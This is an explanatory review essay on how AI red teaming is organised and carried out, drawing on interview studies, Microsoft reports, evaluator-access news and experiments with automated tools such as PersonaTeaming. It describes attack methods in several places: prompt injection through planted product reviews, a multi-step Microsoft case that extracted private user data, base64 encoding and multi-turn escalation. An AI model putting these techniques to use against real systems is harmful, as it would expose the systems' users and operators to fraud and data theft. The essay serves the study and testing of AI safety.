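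Ren and colleagues' second example of inertia has a different cause. Participant 13's manager told the red team to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed those. This left a gap in the testing, because a dishonest customer will use an old trick if it still works. A team of outsiders who knew nothing about the defences would have left the same gap if they had followed the same instruction.

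The researchers suggest bringing in members of the public, who might think of attacks that neither team has considered. That would help with familiarity, but not with a manager who has ruled out the obvious attacks, unless the newcomers were free to try those attacks anyway.

Inside knowledge also saves effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A large model may be able to read a harmful request written in base64, while a small one can't, so a tester who knows the model can't read base64 won't waste time trying it. Knowing where the company will use the model helps too, since a mistake matters much more in a summary of a patient's records than in a short story.

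Access to the complete product also matters. In one Microsoft operation, the testers first used prompts in a less common language to find out which internal functions an application could run. They then planted instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A skilled outsider might have managed the same attack, but would have needed enough time with the whole application to complete all three steps. Westerhoff says her team works with product developers before release, when faults are not yet public and the company's engineers can fix them quietly.

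### What outsiders know and what companies let them see

The strongest reason to use outsiders may be that they know things insiders don't. In *Lessons From Red Teaming*, Microsoft's testers reported that one of the company's model families behaved about as safely in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as in English. But they wanted more work on less common languages and on what counts as harmful in different cultures. In July 2026 the company announced an External Red Team Alliance to bring in more of this knowledge. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that finding many serious failures requires specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

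Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red-team operations. The university gifts are unrestricted, which protects the researchers' independence but means that Microsoft can't require any particular testing in return. The gifts are also modest. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026). If the other 17 laboratories received the same, the total would be $450,000, which would not employ many people for long. The network of specialists seems more likely to change who tests Microsoft's products, depending on how many join and what they get to see.

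Some expertise is available only from governments. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let American and British government institutes test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for threats to national security depends on knowledge that only those institutes and the agencies they work with have.

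Outside evaluators who are given access to a model often have little time to test it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what AI models can do in biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio received four, and reduced the scope of its work to fit. According to a voluntary standard that several such organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model and quickly use up their allowance of requests. Tests run under these conditions can easily miss problems, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

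Besides red teaming, these organisations measure what a model can do and review a company's safety procedures. But their position with the companies resembles participant 8's with his clients. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who turns down an offer of four days' testing may not get to test at all.

Independence is also hard to maintain in a field this small. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has disclosed that its free use of companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with those companies' employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, thinks some overlap is unavoidable, because people with the right expertise will probably have met during their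 careers.

In the autumn of 2026, two laboratories tried to give evaluators insider access while keeping them independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. However, NPR points out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies.

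OpenAI's version, announced in November, gives staff from four organisations access to some internal models, training processes and employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics thought it fell well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

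Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots." Participant 5 had said nearly the opposite, that contact with developers gives a tester the developers' blind spots. Both could be right, because they have different tests in mind. A tester imitating a stranger on the internet may do better without knowing what the engineers were worried about, but one checking whether a company's safeguards work as claimed needs to know what the company built, what it left out and what its staff doubt. A company could get some of both benefits by letting testers attack first and talk to the engineers afterwards, although that would be difficult in four days.

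## Deciding what to test

No team can test for everything, so someone has to decide which failures are worth looking for. Ji and Shea-Blymyer concluded from their 17 interviews that both threat models and organisational context shape red-teaming exercises, although in principle the threat model settles what to test. A team's tests depend on who might cause harm and on what its employer, clients and regulators want. The interviews in China give the most detail on how those wishes reach testers.

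### Where priorities come from

University researchers in the Chinese study by Ren and colleagues often decided for themselves which risks to test, using their own expertise or earlier papers. Company red teamers relied more on other people. They picked up hints from developers, discussed plans with clients, learned from aggressive users or followed checklists from their managers.

These sources lead to different tests. At the hypothetical shop, a developer might mention that the team finished the refund system in a hurry, which would give the tester a good place to start. But developers can only hint at problems they already suspect. A client can say which failures would do the most damage, and can also put parts of the product off limits. Aggressive users show which tricks are popular, and a tester with a checklist doesn't have to choose what to test. Ren and colleagues illustrate each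 source with a single participant, so it isn't clear which is most common.

Testers can also start from a published taxonomy, which sorts possible harms into categories. Ren and colleagues found that this was rarely enough in industry, because red teamers usually have to negotiate their plans with others. They also note that defenders who see the taxonomy in advance will strengthen the system against everything in it. Testers then find little in the listed categories, which helps explain why managers such as participant 13's ask them for something new.

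Starting late further limits what teams can test. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. By then, the shop's tester can still check whether the chatbot obeys a planted review, but it is probably too late to ask whether the chatbot should be able to issue refunds at all, because the answer might mean rebuilding the product.

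### A list of forbidden words

In the clearest case of someone else choosing the tests, participant 13, the risk-management expert, tested a government chatbot with a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Government agencies and firms that monitor online content and public opinion had compiled the list. Participant 10's keyword list served the same purpose at his social media company.

A list like this has advantages. If the shop's list includes a slur, software can search thousands of the chatbot's replies for it almost instantly, two reviewers will agree on whether it is there, and the team can repeat the test after every update. If the law penalises a company for publishing particular words, the company should check for them.

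But the search will miss the same slur with a digit in place of a letter, a joke that relies on a stereotype but uses no slur, or a confident claim that a phone charger is safe to use in the bath. It would also miss the refund attack, since "I have refunded your order" contains no forbidden word. The search can also flag harmless replies, such as when a customer complains about a slur in a product review and the chatbot repeats the word in its apology.

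The list also covers what output to look for but not how someone might get it. If one prompt fails to produce a term, another might succeed, so a clean result depends on how inventive the prompts were. With thousands of terms to cover, a tester may not have time to try many prompts for each.

Ren and colleagues warn that this kind of testing creates tunnel vision. Participant 10's team, for example, discussed nothing beyond its keywords. The lack of any other testing is a bigger problem than the list itself. A company could automate the keyword search and have its testers spend their time on what the search can't detect.

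### "The second least" compliant

Participant 3, who worked on AI-generated content for an online shop, bluntly described how a company might decide how much safety is enough. She said violations were common in the industry, so regulators were unlikely to single out her company, which put shareholders first. It would avoid being the least compliant company but "aim to be the second least", which she thought could be enough to avoid regulators' attention. She thought the safest company would have to sacrifice customer experience.

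Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational mediocracy" for cases where a company has found harms and is willing to deal with them, but removes only the worst. They blame regulation that punishes only the most serious violations, and competition that leads lagging companies to use scarce computing power for better models before safety.

The reasoning makes sense if regulators punish only the worst offender. A company that pays to improve from second-worst to best then gains nothing from the regulator. If every company reasons this way, they will all try to stay just ahead of whoever is last, and the general standard could be very low. The strategy is risky, though, because companies keep their test results private and can't be sure who is last. It also stops working if a regulator sets a fixed standard and checks every company against it.

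There is little evidence that companies behave like this. Most of it comes from one person, whom Ren and colleagues call an engineer in one place and an internal red teamer in another, and nothing suggests that she set her company's policy. Ren and colleagues describe her remark as ironic. She may have been accurately describing what her managers wanted or joking about them.

The researchers discuss the keyword cases under the same heading, but these also don't quite fit their definition. Participant 3's company seems to have known about problems and chosen to fix only some, whereas a team that tests only for listed words may never discover other problems. More pressure from regulators might help with the failure to fix known problems, but it could worsen the failure to discover others if the company responds by lengthening the list.

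### Attackers, content and the people at risk

What a team tests also depends on what its members think their job is. The two outsourced red teamers in the Chinese study described their job mainly as a security task. Five other participants, including the tester at the online shop and two university researchers, emphasised preventing harmful content. One of the researchers compared red teams to security guards who protect an AI system from harmful information. Participant 9, the full-time company red teamer, said he tested users as well as systems to see how both reacted.

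A red teamer testing a shop's chatbot will probably start with the refund system if they think of the job as security, or with whether it makes offensive jokes if they think of the job as content moderation. Either way, they may not test whether it answers customers' ordinary questions correctly.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 academics who make red-teaming datasets and found that 20 treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. These 20 wanted to cover as much of that space as possible, with varied attacks and at a reasonable cost. The other two treated red teaming as detection. They decided beforehand what counted as hate speech, for example, and then measured how well they could identify it. The researchers attribute the difference to the interviewees' training and associate the search view with reinforcement learning, in which a system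 learns by trial and error. Training can't be the whole explanation, because only four of the 22 gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their background.

Neither view requires a tester to say who might get hurt. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that their interviewees often assessed risks for people in general without answering "risk for whom". One of the vague answers in the Chinese study was teenagers whose psychological state AI might affect. Teenagers are a reasonable group to worry about, but naming them doesn't tell a tester what to try, because a 13-year-old who asks the shop's chatbot about diet pills faces a different danger from one who spends all night talking to an AI companion.

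User research could fill in these details. Product designers routinely interview people, survey them or watch them use a product, but few of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed used such research to decide which harms to test for. The main exception was participant 7, whose company recruited aggressive users and whose team had surveyed people about false disaster alerts. The researchers think late testing is partly to blame, because designers do most of their user research before the red team arrives.

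They recommend studying both malicious and vulnerable users, and involving red teamers from the start of development. This seems sensible, although they acknowledge that it would add work for people who already have a lot to cope with. An easier first step would be to give red teamers whatever the company already knows, such as customer complaints. At the shop, a hundred complaints about wrong delivery dates would be better evidence of what to test than a tester's guess about what customers find upsetting.

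### Who decides what counts as harm

Even a team with good information about its users has to decide which outputs are unacceptable, and people disagree about this. An industry practitioner who worked on responsible AI told Singh and colleagues that debates about these systems come from "uncertainty with what we desire to begin with". The researchers give the example of Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Most observers attributed this to a hidden step that added words about diversity to users' requests, so that a request for pictures of chief executives wouldn't return only white men. A red team that tested requests for chief executives would have approved of the results, while one that tested historical scenes would have reported a failure.

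Singh and colleagues argue that a company's employees shouldn't settle such questions alone. One of their interviewees, an industry safety specialist, helped to organise a public red-teaming competition because she thought safety had to be "defined continuously by a broad range of people". But the researchers also observe that public events let people judge only systems that companies have already built. Organisers may also limit what participants test. One interviewee in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study ran jailbreaking challenges and gave participants specific scenarios and constraints. Participants in such an event can show that a system fails at a task, but they have less say over which tasks should be set.

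The dataset makers had more freedom than most company testers, but many still used categories that someone else had chosen. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. One popular dataset, BeaverTails, sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. Other makers filtered their material with software such as OpenAI's moderation tool, and so adopted its developers' idea of what is harmful. A category that the original developers missed can stay missing from later projects. Some interviewees reused datasets because it made new results easier to compare with old ones.

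Even those who reused data had to choose what to include. One doctoral student included mostly requests for help with illegal acts because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known test set because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. These decisions may have been sensible, but someone who sees only the final score wouldn't know about them.

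Interviewees who built datasets from scratch had to choose the categories themselves. A research scientist in Israel led a team that wanted to test how models treat stigmatised groups. The team collected stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the ones that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the US. The test may work well for American users, but it could miss groups stigmatised elsewhere.

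Two other interviewees worked from conversations between people and chatbots. One fixed 22 categories before testing began, which made the results systematic but left no obvious place for unexpected harms. The other read the conversations first and then sorted them into six types of risk. This can reveal such harms, although another researcher might have sorted the same conversations differently. A team could combine the two methods by starting with fixed categories and reviewing whatever doesn't fit.

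None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming, though one suggested that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would notice things that computer scientists miss. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend asking domain experts and the affected groups to help write the categories. They work in human-computer interaction, which specialises in such methods, so their preference is unsurprising. Their interviews show that the current categories are narrow, but not that categories written with this help would catch more harm.

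### Microsoft's threat model

Microsoft's AI red team has published a more orderly way to decide what to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it an ontology, meaning a set of named parts and the relations between them. Its five main parts are the system; the actor; the tactics, techniques and procedures; the weakness; and the impact. The table applies them to two tests of the shop's chatbot.

| Part | Meaning | A planted review | A question about returns |
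|---|---|---|---|
| System | The complete model or product under test | The chatbot with its reviews, order records and refund system | The same |
| Actor | The person whom the tester imitates | A dishonest customer | An honest customer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of an attack, the methods used and the steps needed to repeat it | Get text in front of the model; use prompt injection; post the review, then ask about the product | No attack; ask in ordinary words whether the shop takes back a worn coat |
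| Weakness | The flaw that makes the failure possible | The model treats a customer's text as an instruction, and nobody approves refunds | The model invents a policy when it doesn't know the real one |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The shop pays money it doesn't owe | The customer buys a coat that the shop won't take back |

Although impact comes last in the ontology, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start there and work backwards. The shop's team would first ask what could go wrong for the shop and its customers, given what the chatbot can do and where the shop uses it. It would then look for ways to cause those problems. A team that started with a favourite jailbreak might show that it works without finding out whether it could harm the shop or its customers.

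This approach also helps a team notice weaknesses that have nothing to do with the AI model. In one Microsoft operation, the team found that a video-processing product relied on an outdated piece of software. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to reach the company's internal resources. The team would not have found this by testing only the model's answers or by using a list of forbidden words.

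The ontology is broader than the security view of the job because the actor doesn't have to be malicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. In one operation, the team imitated an average user of an image generator by requesting pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex. They generated 50 images for each prompt and tallied how the model depicted the people.

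Security terms fit some of these cases badly. When the team tested how a chatbot treats people in distress, it recorded "Defense Evasion" as one of the tactics because testers had to role-play, but someone thinking about self-harm isn't trying to evade anything. The problem is mostly one of labels, though a tester who thinks in terms of attacks may write less natural conversations than one who thinks about what such a person would say.

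A more serious gap is that the ontology has no separate field for the person who gets hurt. A team can name the victim under impact, as Microsoft's did in the distress case, but it could also write only "generation of harmful content". With a separate field, testers would have to say who gets hurt, a question many interviewees answered vaguely.

The ontology also doesn't specify which impacts matter most or who decides. At Microsoft, the red team defines categories of harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI, so the company controls the definitions. Bullwinkel and colleagues recognise that frameworks can be too restrictive and encourage other teams to use only the parts that help.

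### Does the wording of the instructions matter?

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined how much depends on how testers are instructed. They reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 works on automated red teaming, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single field such as medicine or cybersecurity. They also ranged from defining harm in detail to not defining it at all.

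The researchers then ran a simulation using five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target three types of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy), each at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For example, the physical versions targeted physical harm in general, loss of life, or instructions for making the poison ricin.

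The same attacking model followed each version to write 100 attacks, which it then refined against each of five target models. Another model judged whether the attacks had worked. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, with these success rates:

| Harm named | Broad category | Narrower category | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
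| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The average supports Feffer and colleagues' summary that the broadest and most specific instructions did better than those in between, but only psychological harm shows this pattern. For the other two types of harm, attacks became less successful as the instructions became more specific. One likely reason is that developers guard their models closely against well-known dangers such as ricin. The study used only one specific example for each type of harm, so a different example might have changed the last column.

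Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%). They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (14.9%) than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker something to copy, while a formal definition may prompt the target model to refuse.

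These differences are harder to interpret than the ones in the table. The researchers set the type of harm and level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original documents, so any other difference between those documents could explain the results. About 500 attempts also shared each version of the instructions, which made the attempts less independent than the statistical tests assume. The very small p-values probably overstate how certain the findings are.

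The type of harm that testers look for affects the success rate almost as much as which model they attack. The researchers calculated that changing the target model typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and changing the type of harm by about 1.24. If an attack starts with a 17% chance of success, multiplying its odds by 1.31 raises that chance to about 21%, and multiplying them by 1.24 raises it to about 20%.

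But asking for psychological harm instead of physical harm changes the subject more than the wording. The study gives good evidence that the subject affects the results and weaker evidence that phrasing does. It also mainly measures how often attacks succeeded, and that rate can rise without the attacks exposing any new weakness. Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more advanced model, as attacker and as target, and found the same main patterns. They didn't test human red teamers, who can ask what an instruction means or ignore it when they notice something more interesting.

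Their practical advice is sound anyway. They argue that an exercise can't show the absence of harms that nobody asked the testers to look for, and that readers need to know the instructions before they can interpret a success rate. Participant 13's keyword list was in effect such an instruction, so a report that his chatbot had passed would mean little to someone who didn't know about the list.

### What the law prevents testers from trying

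For most harms, a team can test whether a system will produce something by asking it to. Child sexual abuse material is different, because the law limits what anyone may generate, possess or evaluate, even for safety testing. The Technology Coalition, an industry body that works against online child sexual exploitation, explains in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) how companies work within these limits. It describes the law only in general terms.

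The paper mainly recommends testing lawful substitutes. Child-safety specialists and lawyers help the team decide which risks it can test directly and which need a substitute. For example, a team might check separately whether an image generator's safeguards recognise that an ordinary picture shows a child, and whether they block sexual images of adults. If both work, the system is more likely to block sexual images of children. The team can't be sure, however, because safeguards that work separately may fail together, and it can't legally check by trying to generate such images.

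A system may also produce illegal material when nobody asked for it. The coalition states that companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for these reports, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. It advises them to agree on a procedure before testing starts, so that testers know what to do if they see something illegal. It has also created a standard form for telling NCMEC that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, because investigators could otherwise waste time looking for an offender who doesn't exist.

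The coalition wants policymakers to create legal conditions that allow "clearly defined and robust safety testing". Its members would benefit because they carry the legal risk when a test goes wrong, but children might also benefit if companies could find failures that substitutes miss. Any exemption would have to be narrow, or people could use "red teaming" as an excuse for making the material. Until the law changes, a company whose safeguards pass every lawful test may still not know whether they would stop a determined offender.

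## Running the tests by hand and by machine

Ren and colleagues sort the work their interviewees described into four steps: hypothesising risks, designing tests, attacking the system and proposing ways to reduce the harm. They note that this sequence is their own synthesis and may differ between organisations.

### Four steps in one working day

Participant 9, a full-time red teamer, described a day that closely fits these steps. The table shows it alongside the planted-review test at the hypothetical shop.

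| Step | Participant 9's day | The shop's test |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesise risks | Reads about new AI technology and gathers information on threats | Someone might plant an instruction in a product review |
| Design tests | Plans with colleagues and sets up a testing environment | Write 200 versions of the review and build a copy of the shop to try them in |
| Attack | Simulates attacks and watches how the system responds | Post each version, ask the chatbot about the product and see whether it issues a refund |
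| Propose mitigations | Analyses the results, writes a report and sends suggestions to other departments | Recommend that a person approve refunds |

The table simplifies the work. A tester whose attack fails has to decide whether the system is safe or the attack was poor, and may design another. In the account Ren and colleagues quote, participant 9 doesn't mention repeating the attacks after other departments have made their changes. If the shop's tester skipped this step, nobody would know whether a new filter stops planted reviews in general or only the wording in the report.

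Testers also differ in how they attack. Participants 7, 8 and 11 overwhelmed systems with large amounts of input, while participant 13 used role play. Participant 12, a university researcher, used optimisation algorithms, which make many small changes to a prompt and keep the ones that bring the model closer to failing. Participant 15 said harmful output had become subtler, so an effective attack now depended on computing power and on training a model with hostile examples.

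### Why attack and repair fall to the same people

Participant 9 did some of the blue team's work as well as the red team's by sending suggestions for improvement along with his findings. Participant 11 and her colleagues on the fashion app went further, capturing the relevant data after each attack and working out where the fault was and how to fix it.

Ren and colleagues attribute this overlap to limited resources, pressure to work efficiently and the need to keep adapting to generative systems. At the shop, for example, a tester who has spent all morning planting reviews knows which wordings trigger a refund. Another engineer would need time to rediscover this, and by then the developer may have updated the model. The team can also use the successful attacks to check a new filter.

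Combining the roles may also affect which problems a tester reports. The defenders could not fix the flaw that let participant 8's team into the weather software, because it was part of the system's basic design. A tester whose managers expect a solution with every finding might be tempted to omit or understate a flaw like that.

Separating the roles also causes problems. Ren and colleagues quote earlier research which found that red teamers often end up grading the defenders, which can lead to blame, distrust and low morale. Participant 7's boss, who wanted the blue team to win, treated the exercise as a contest. People who repair what they break have less reason to see it as a contest, but nobody else checks their repairs.

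Ren and colleagues report mixed roles in several organisations, but they give only two detailed examples, participants 9 and 11. Participant 11 was an engineer before she became a red teamer, so the overlap in her case came from her engineering job.

### Working by hand

Inie and colleagues give the fullest account of manual testing, based on interviews they conducted in 2022–23. They describe it as a search for a model's limits, without malicious intent, in which people write their own attacks and build on one another's ideas. One interviewee said it felt like hacking "in the sense of hacking at something with a machete". Inie and colleagues also think it takes an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why some mixtures work.

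The researchers set out to study people who wrote prompts themselves, so the study can't show that manual work is more common or more effective than automated work. It does show what those people were trying to do. One interviewee described prompt engineering as getting a model to do what you want, and red teaming as getting it to do something its creators did not want.

Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described falling into a sort of trance and spending an hour or two on an experiment he hadn't meant to start. Many were also concerned about harm. One wanted the public to see that a model's safeguards would fail at once against a clever opponent. Others had professional reasons, including one who hoped to get a job doing it.

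A person's motive affects when they stop trying. One interviewee tried to get a model to write a fight between two fictional characters, but it had them discuss their feelings and hug. He found this more entertaining than a fight. A company tester checking whether the model would write violent scenes would have had to record a failed attempt and try again.

Most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They tended to use each reply to decide what to try next, and experienced people relied on intuition about what would work. This lets a tester follow up on something unexpected, but it makes it hard to describe afterwards what was tested.

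One interviewee was more systematic, listing 10 or 20 approaches along one side of a table and characteristics such as race, gender and age along the other, then trying the combinations to see where the model failed most. With 20 approaches and seven characteristics, trying all 140 combinations at 15 minutes each would take 35 hours, which helps explain why people want to automate this kind of work.

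Interviewees learned much of their skill from other people. They found ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, where members posted screenshots of what had worked, and they were careful to give credit. One estimated that the active group on Twitter was at most about a dozen people. Professional red teamers used the same sources. One said that their team began with an academic framework, then started over and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". Some professionals also had an invitation-only Slack group open to red teamers from any employer.

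Sharing helps testers learn, but it also gives a working attack to anyone who wants to misuse it. One interviewee had received a single complaint, from someone who thought publicising jailbreaks would encourage more of them. Developers read the same posts and update their models, so a prompt that works today may fail next week. Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques went out of date sooner than the general strategies behind them.

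This makes good records valuable, but most interviewees had no organised way to track their prompts or the models' replies. One described his notes as "a jumbled mess", and many thought they should be more disciplined. One interviewee did keep a spreadsheet that scored each model. Missing records matter less to a hobbyist than to a company, which can't repeat a test after an update unless someone saved the prompt, the model version and the reply.

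### Three sources of test prompts

A team that wants to repeat its tests needs a written collection of them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the dataset makers they interviewed got their prompts in three ways.

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | The makers can fit the prompts to a particular application | It takes the most work, and the prompts reflect the makers' own ideas of harm |
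| Repurposed from existing datasets | It is quick, and others can compare the results with earlier work | The new set inherits the old one's gaps, errors and repetition |
| Derived from people's interactions with models | It captures wording and tricks that researchers might not think of | The range depends on who took part and what they were trying to do |

Twelve of the 22 interviewees created their own datasets and ten reused existing ones. Four worked from human interactions, including one whom the researchers also count among the ten who reused datasets.

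The research scientist whose team built the test on stigmatised groups started by asking what the application was for, because an insurance company's system needs different tests from a customer-service agent's. He used a language model to generate prompts across many categories of risk and added human-written prompts, which he found subtler and more sophisticated. At the shop, a model could quickly produce hundreds of questions about returns, while a former customer-service worker might remember an unusual case, such as a customer returning half of a set.

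People who reused data sometimes had little choice, because few datasets existed when they began. A large dataset can contain fewer distinct tests than it seems to. A doctoral student who used BeaverTails found more than 100 harmful actions in it, but most were rewordings of others. Another student noticed the same problem in AdvBench, a widely used set of about 500 hostile prompts.

Repetition of this kind can distort an attack success rate. Suppose a set of 100 prompts contains 90 rewordings of one request and ten prompts that each ask for something different. If a model refuses all 90 rewordings but gives in to the other ten prompts, the attack success rate is 10%. If the team kept only one version of the repeated request, the rate for the same model would be ten out of 11, or 91%. Several interviewees therefore wanted diversity as well as coverage, since a search can produce thousands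 of prompts that differ by only a few words.

The four interviewees who worked from human interactions gathered them in different ways. One ran jailbreaking competitions, and another held sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque. A research engineer in South Korea collected discussions from an online forum where users explained how they tried to "tame" a social chatbot. This material can surprise a researcher, but it is never complete. The competition organiser called the range of possible attacks "a moving target" because people keep finding new ones.

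Translating a dataset doesn't make it suitable for users elsewhere. One interviewee had seen a model asked in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time affects eyesight. The English answer warned that the user would inevitably go blind and added a sarcastic remark about getting it over with. The Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A tester looking only for cruelty would have missed the bad advice in Chinese. The South Korean engineer pointed out that cultural differences can also make an acceptable reply sound wrong. Telling someone they have asked a good question is normal in English but strange in Korean.

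### What a single prompt misses

Nineteen of the 22 dataset makers worked on single-turn tests, in which the tester sends one message and examines one reply. Only three worked on conversations. One of these three had found that a model may refuse a dangerous request made openly, yet provide the same information when asked over several messages that hide the purpose.

The shop's chatbot will probably refuse a customer who asks for 90% off. Another customer might first ask whether the shop values loyalty, then whether loyal customers ever get special treatment, and then how large a discount they could expect. The chatbot might end up promising something the shop never offered, but testing any one message alone would find nothing wrong because each question is reasonable.

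A fixed list of prompts works poorly for testing conversations of several turns because a good second message depends on the first reply. If the tester has ten plausible messages to choose from at each turn, there are 100,000 possible five-turn conversations, too many to write in advance. A person, or software that can react to replies, has to choose which ones to pursue.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the difference is large. Singhania and colleagues found that certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English. In mental health, Chen and colleagues found that five of six models soon answered a user's original harmful question in at least one scenario. Both results support testing conversations, but neither measures how often a typical user would meet the problem. An increase of 71% could mean a rise from 10% to about 17%, or from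 50% to about 86%, and a model had to fail in only one scenario to be counted among the five.

Some harms also develop gradually, even when nobody is attacking. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mention chatbots that keep flirting after a user has rejected them, or that use emotional persuasion. They recommend examining a conversation as it happens, to see when it becomes harmful, as well as judging it at the end. This would take more work than scoring single replies, which is probably one reason so few of their interviewees did it.

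### Why testers didn't rely on the tools

Automated tools could run far more tests than people can. Eleven of the 15 main participants in the Chinese study had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the ones available. Participant 8 said the available tools performed poorly, participant 5 said they weren't accurate, and participant 10 said they were "not consistent with our needs".

These complaints may concern different tasks. Participant 10 said that software could not accurately judge some content, so a person still had to review it. He was objecting to automated judging, and a tool that is bad at judging could still be useful for writing attacks. His team also tested for listed keywords, which is one of the easier things to automate, so he was presumably thinking of harmful replies that keywords would not catch.

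A few participants used AI for particular tasks. Participant 7 used ChatGPT to rewrite misinformation because his scripts had found few good examples online. The AI produced more versions of material that a person had chosen. Ren and colleagues see it as a way for a small team to do more, not as a replacement for the team.

Generating more versions of one false story only tests the same trick again, though. If the shop's tester asks a model for 200 rewordings of a planted review, the results may show how well the chatbot resists that trick, but they won't reveal a problem with the delivery system. Repurposed datasets have the same weakness.

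Participant 12 wanted tools that could adapt to different fields. He thought human experts would have to supply the first examples and principles for each field, because software has nothing to learn from when a field is new. His own use of optimisation algorithms shows that "automated tool" is a loose term, because someone who writes such software for research may not think of it as a tool in participant 10's sense.

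These complaints probably date from 2024 or earlier, and newer work gives some idea of which ones still hold.

### A trial with 11 practitioners

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that rewrites attacks from the point of view of an invented person. It builds on RainbowPlus, an existing program that takes a prompt a model should refuse and rewrites it using combinations of risk category and attack style. These combinations resemble the table of approaches and characteristics that one of the manual testers used. The tool adds a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, so that the rewritten prompt reflects that person's knowledge, circumstances and motives.

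They first tested the method without human testers, on six target models from three families. These were the average results for some of the versions they tried:

| Persona used to rewrite the prompts | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One expert, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Experts invented by the software | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| One ordinary user, a stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
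| One ordinary user, a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Ordinary users invented by the software | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words, so prompts can score as diverse even if they ask for the same thing. Expert personas made attacks more successful, while most of the ordinary-user personas increased variety more than success. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, judged the replies and was one of the targets, so any blind spot it had could have affected the results at several points.

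Deng and colleagues then gave an interactive version to 11 practitioners who test generative AI in industry. Each participant spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using risk categories and attack styles, and 30 using personas. In the persona session, they described a person in their own words, and the software rewrote a prompt to suit that persona. They could then edit the result, change the persona or ask for suggestions. A ten-minute interview followed.

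The practitioners liked the tool, and all of them said it produced prompts they wouldn't have thought of, even from personas they had written themselves. One wrote a persona of a product designer, and the tool produced a prompt in which a frustrated designer asked for a speech that would undermine disabled people's needs. The target model complied. Others used the suggestions when they were stuck, without following them closely, and one compared this to brainstorming ideas for cocktails.

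All 11 people kept editing the prompts after the tool had rewritten them, and those who made more edits tended to have more attacks succeed (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer succeed (−0.68). Deng and colleagues conclude that continuing to refine a prompt is more productive than writing more personas.

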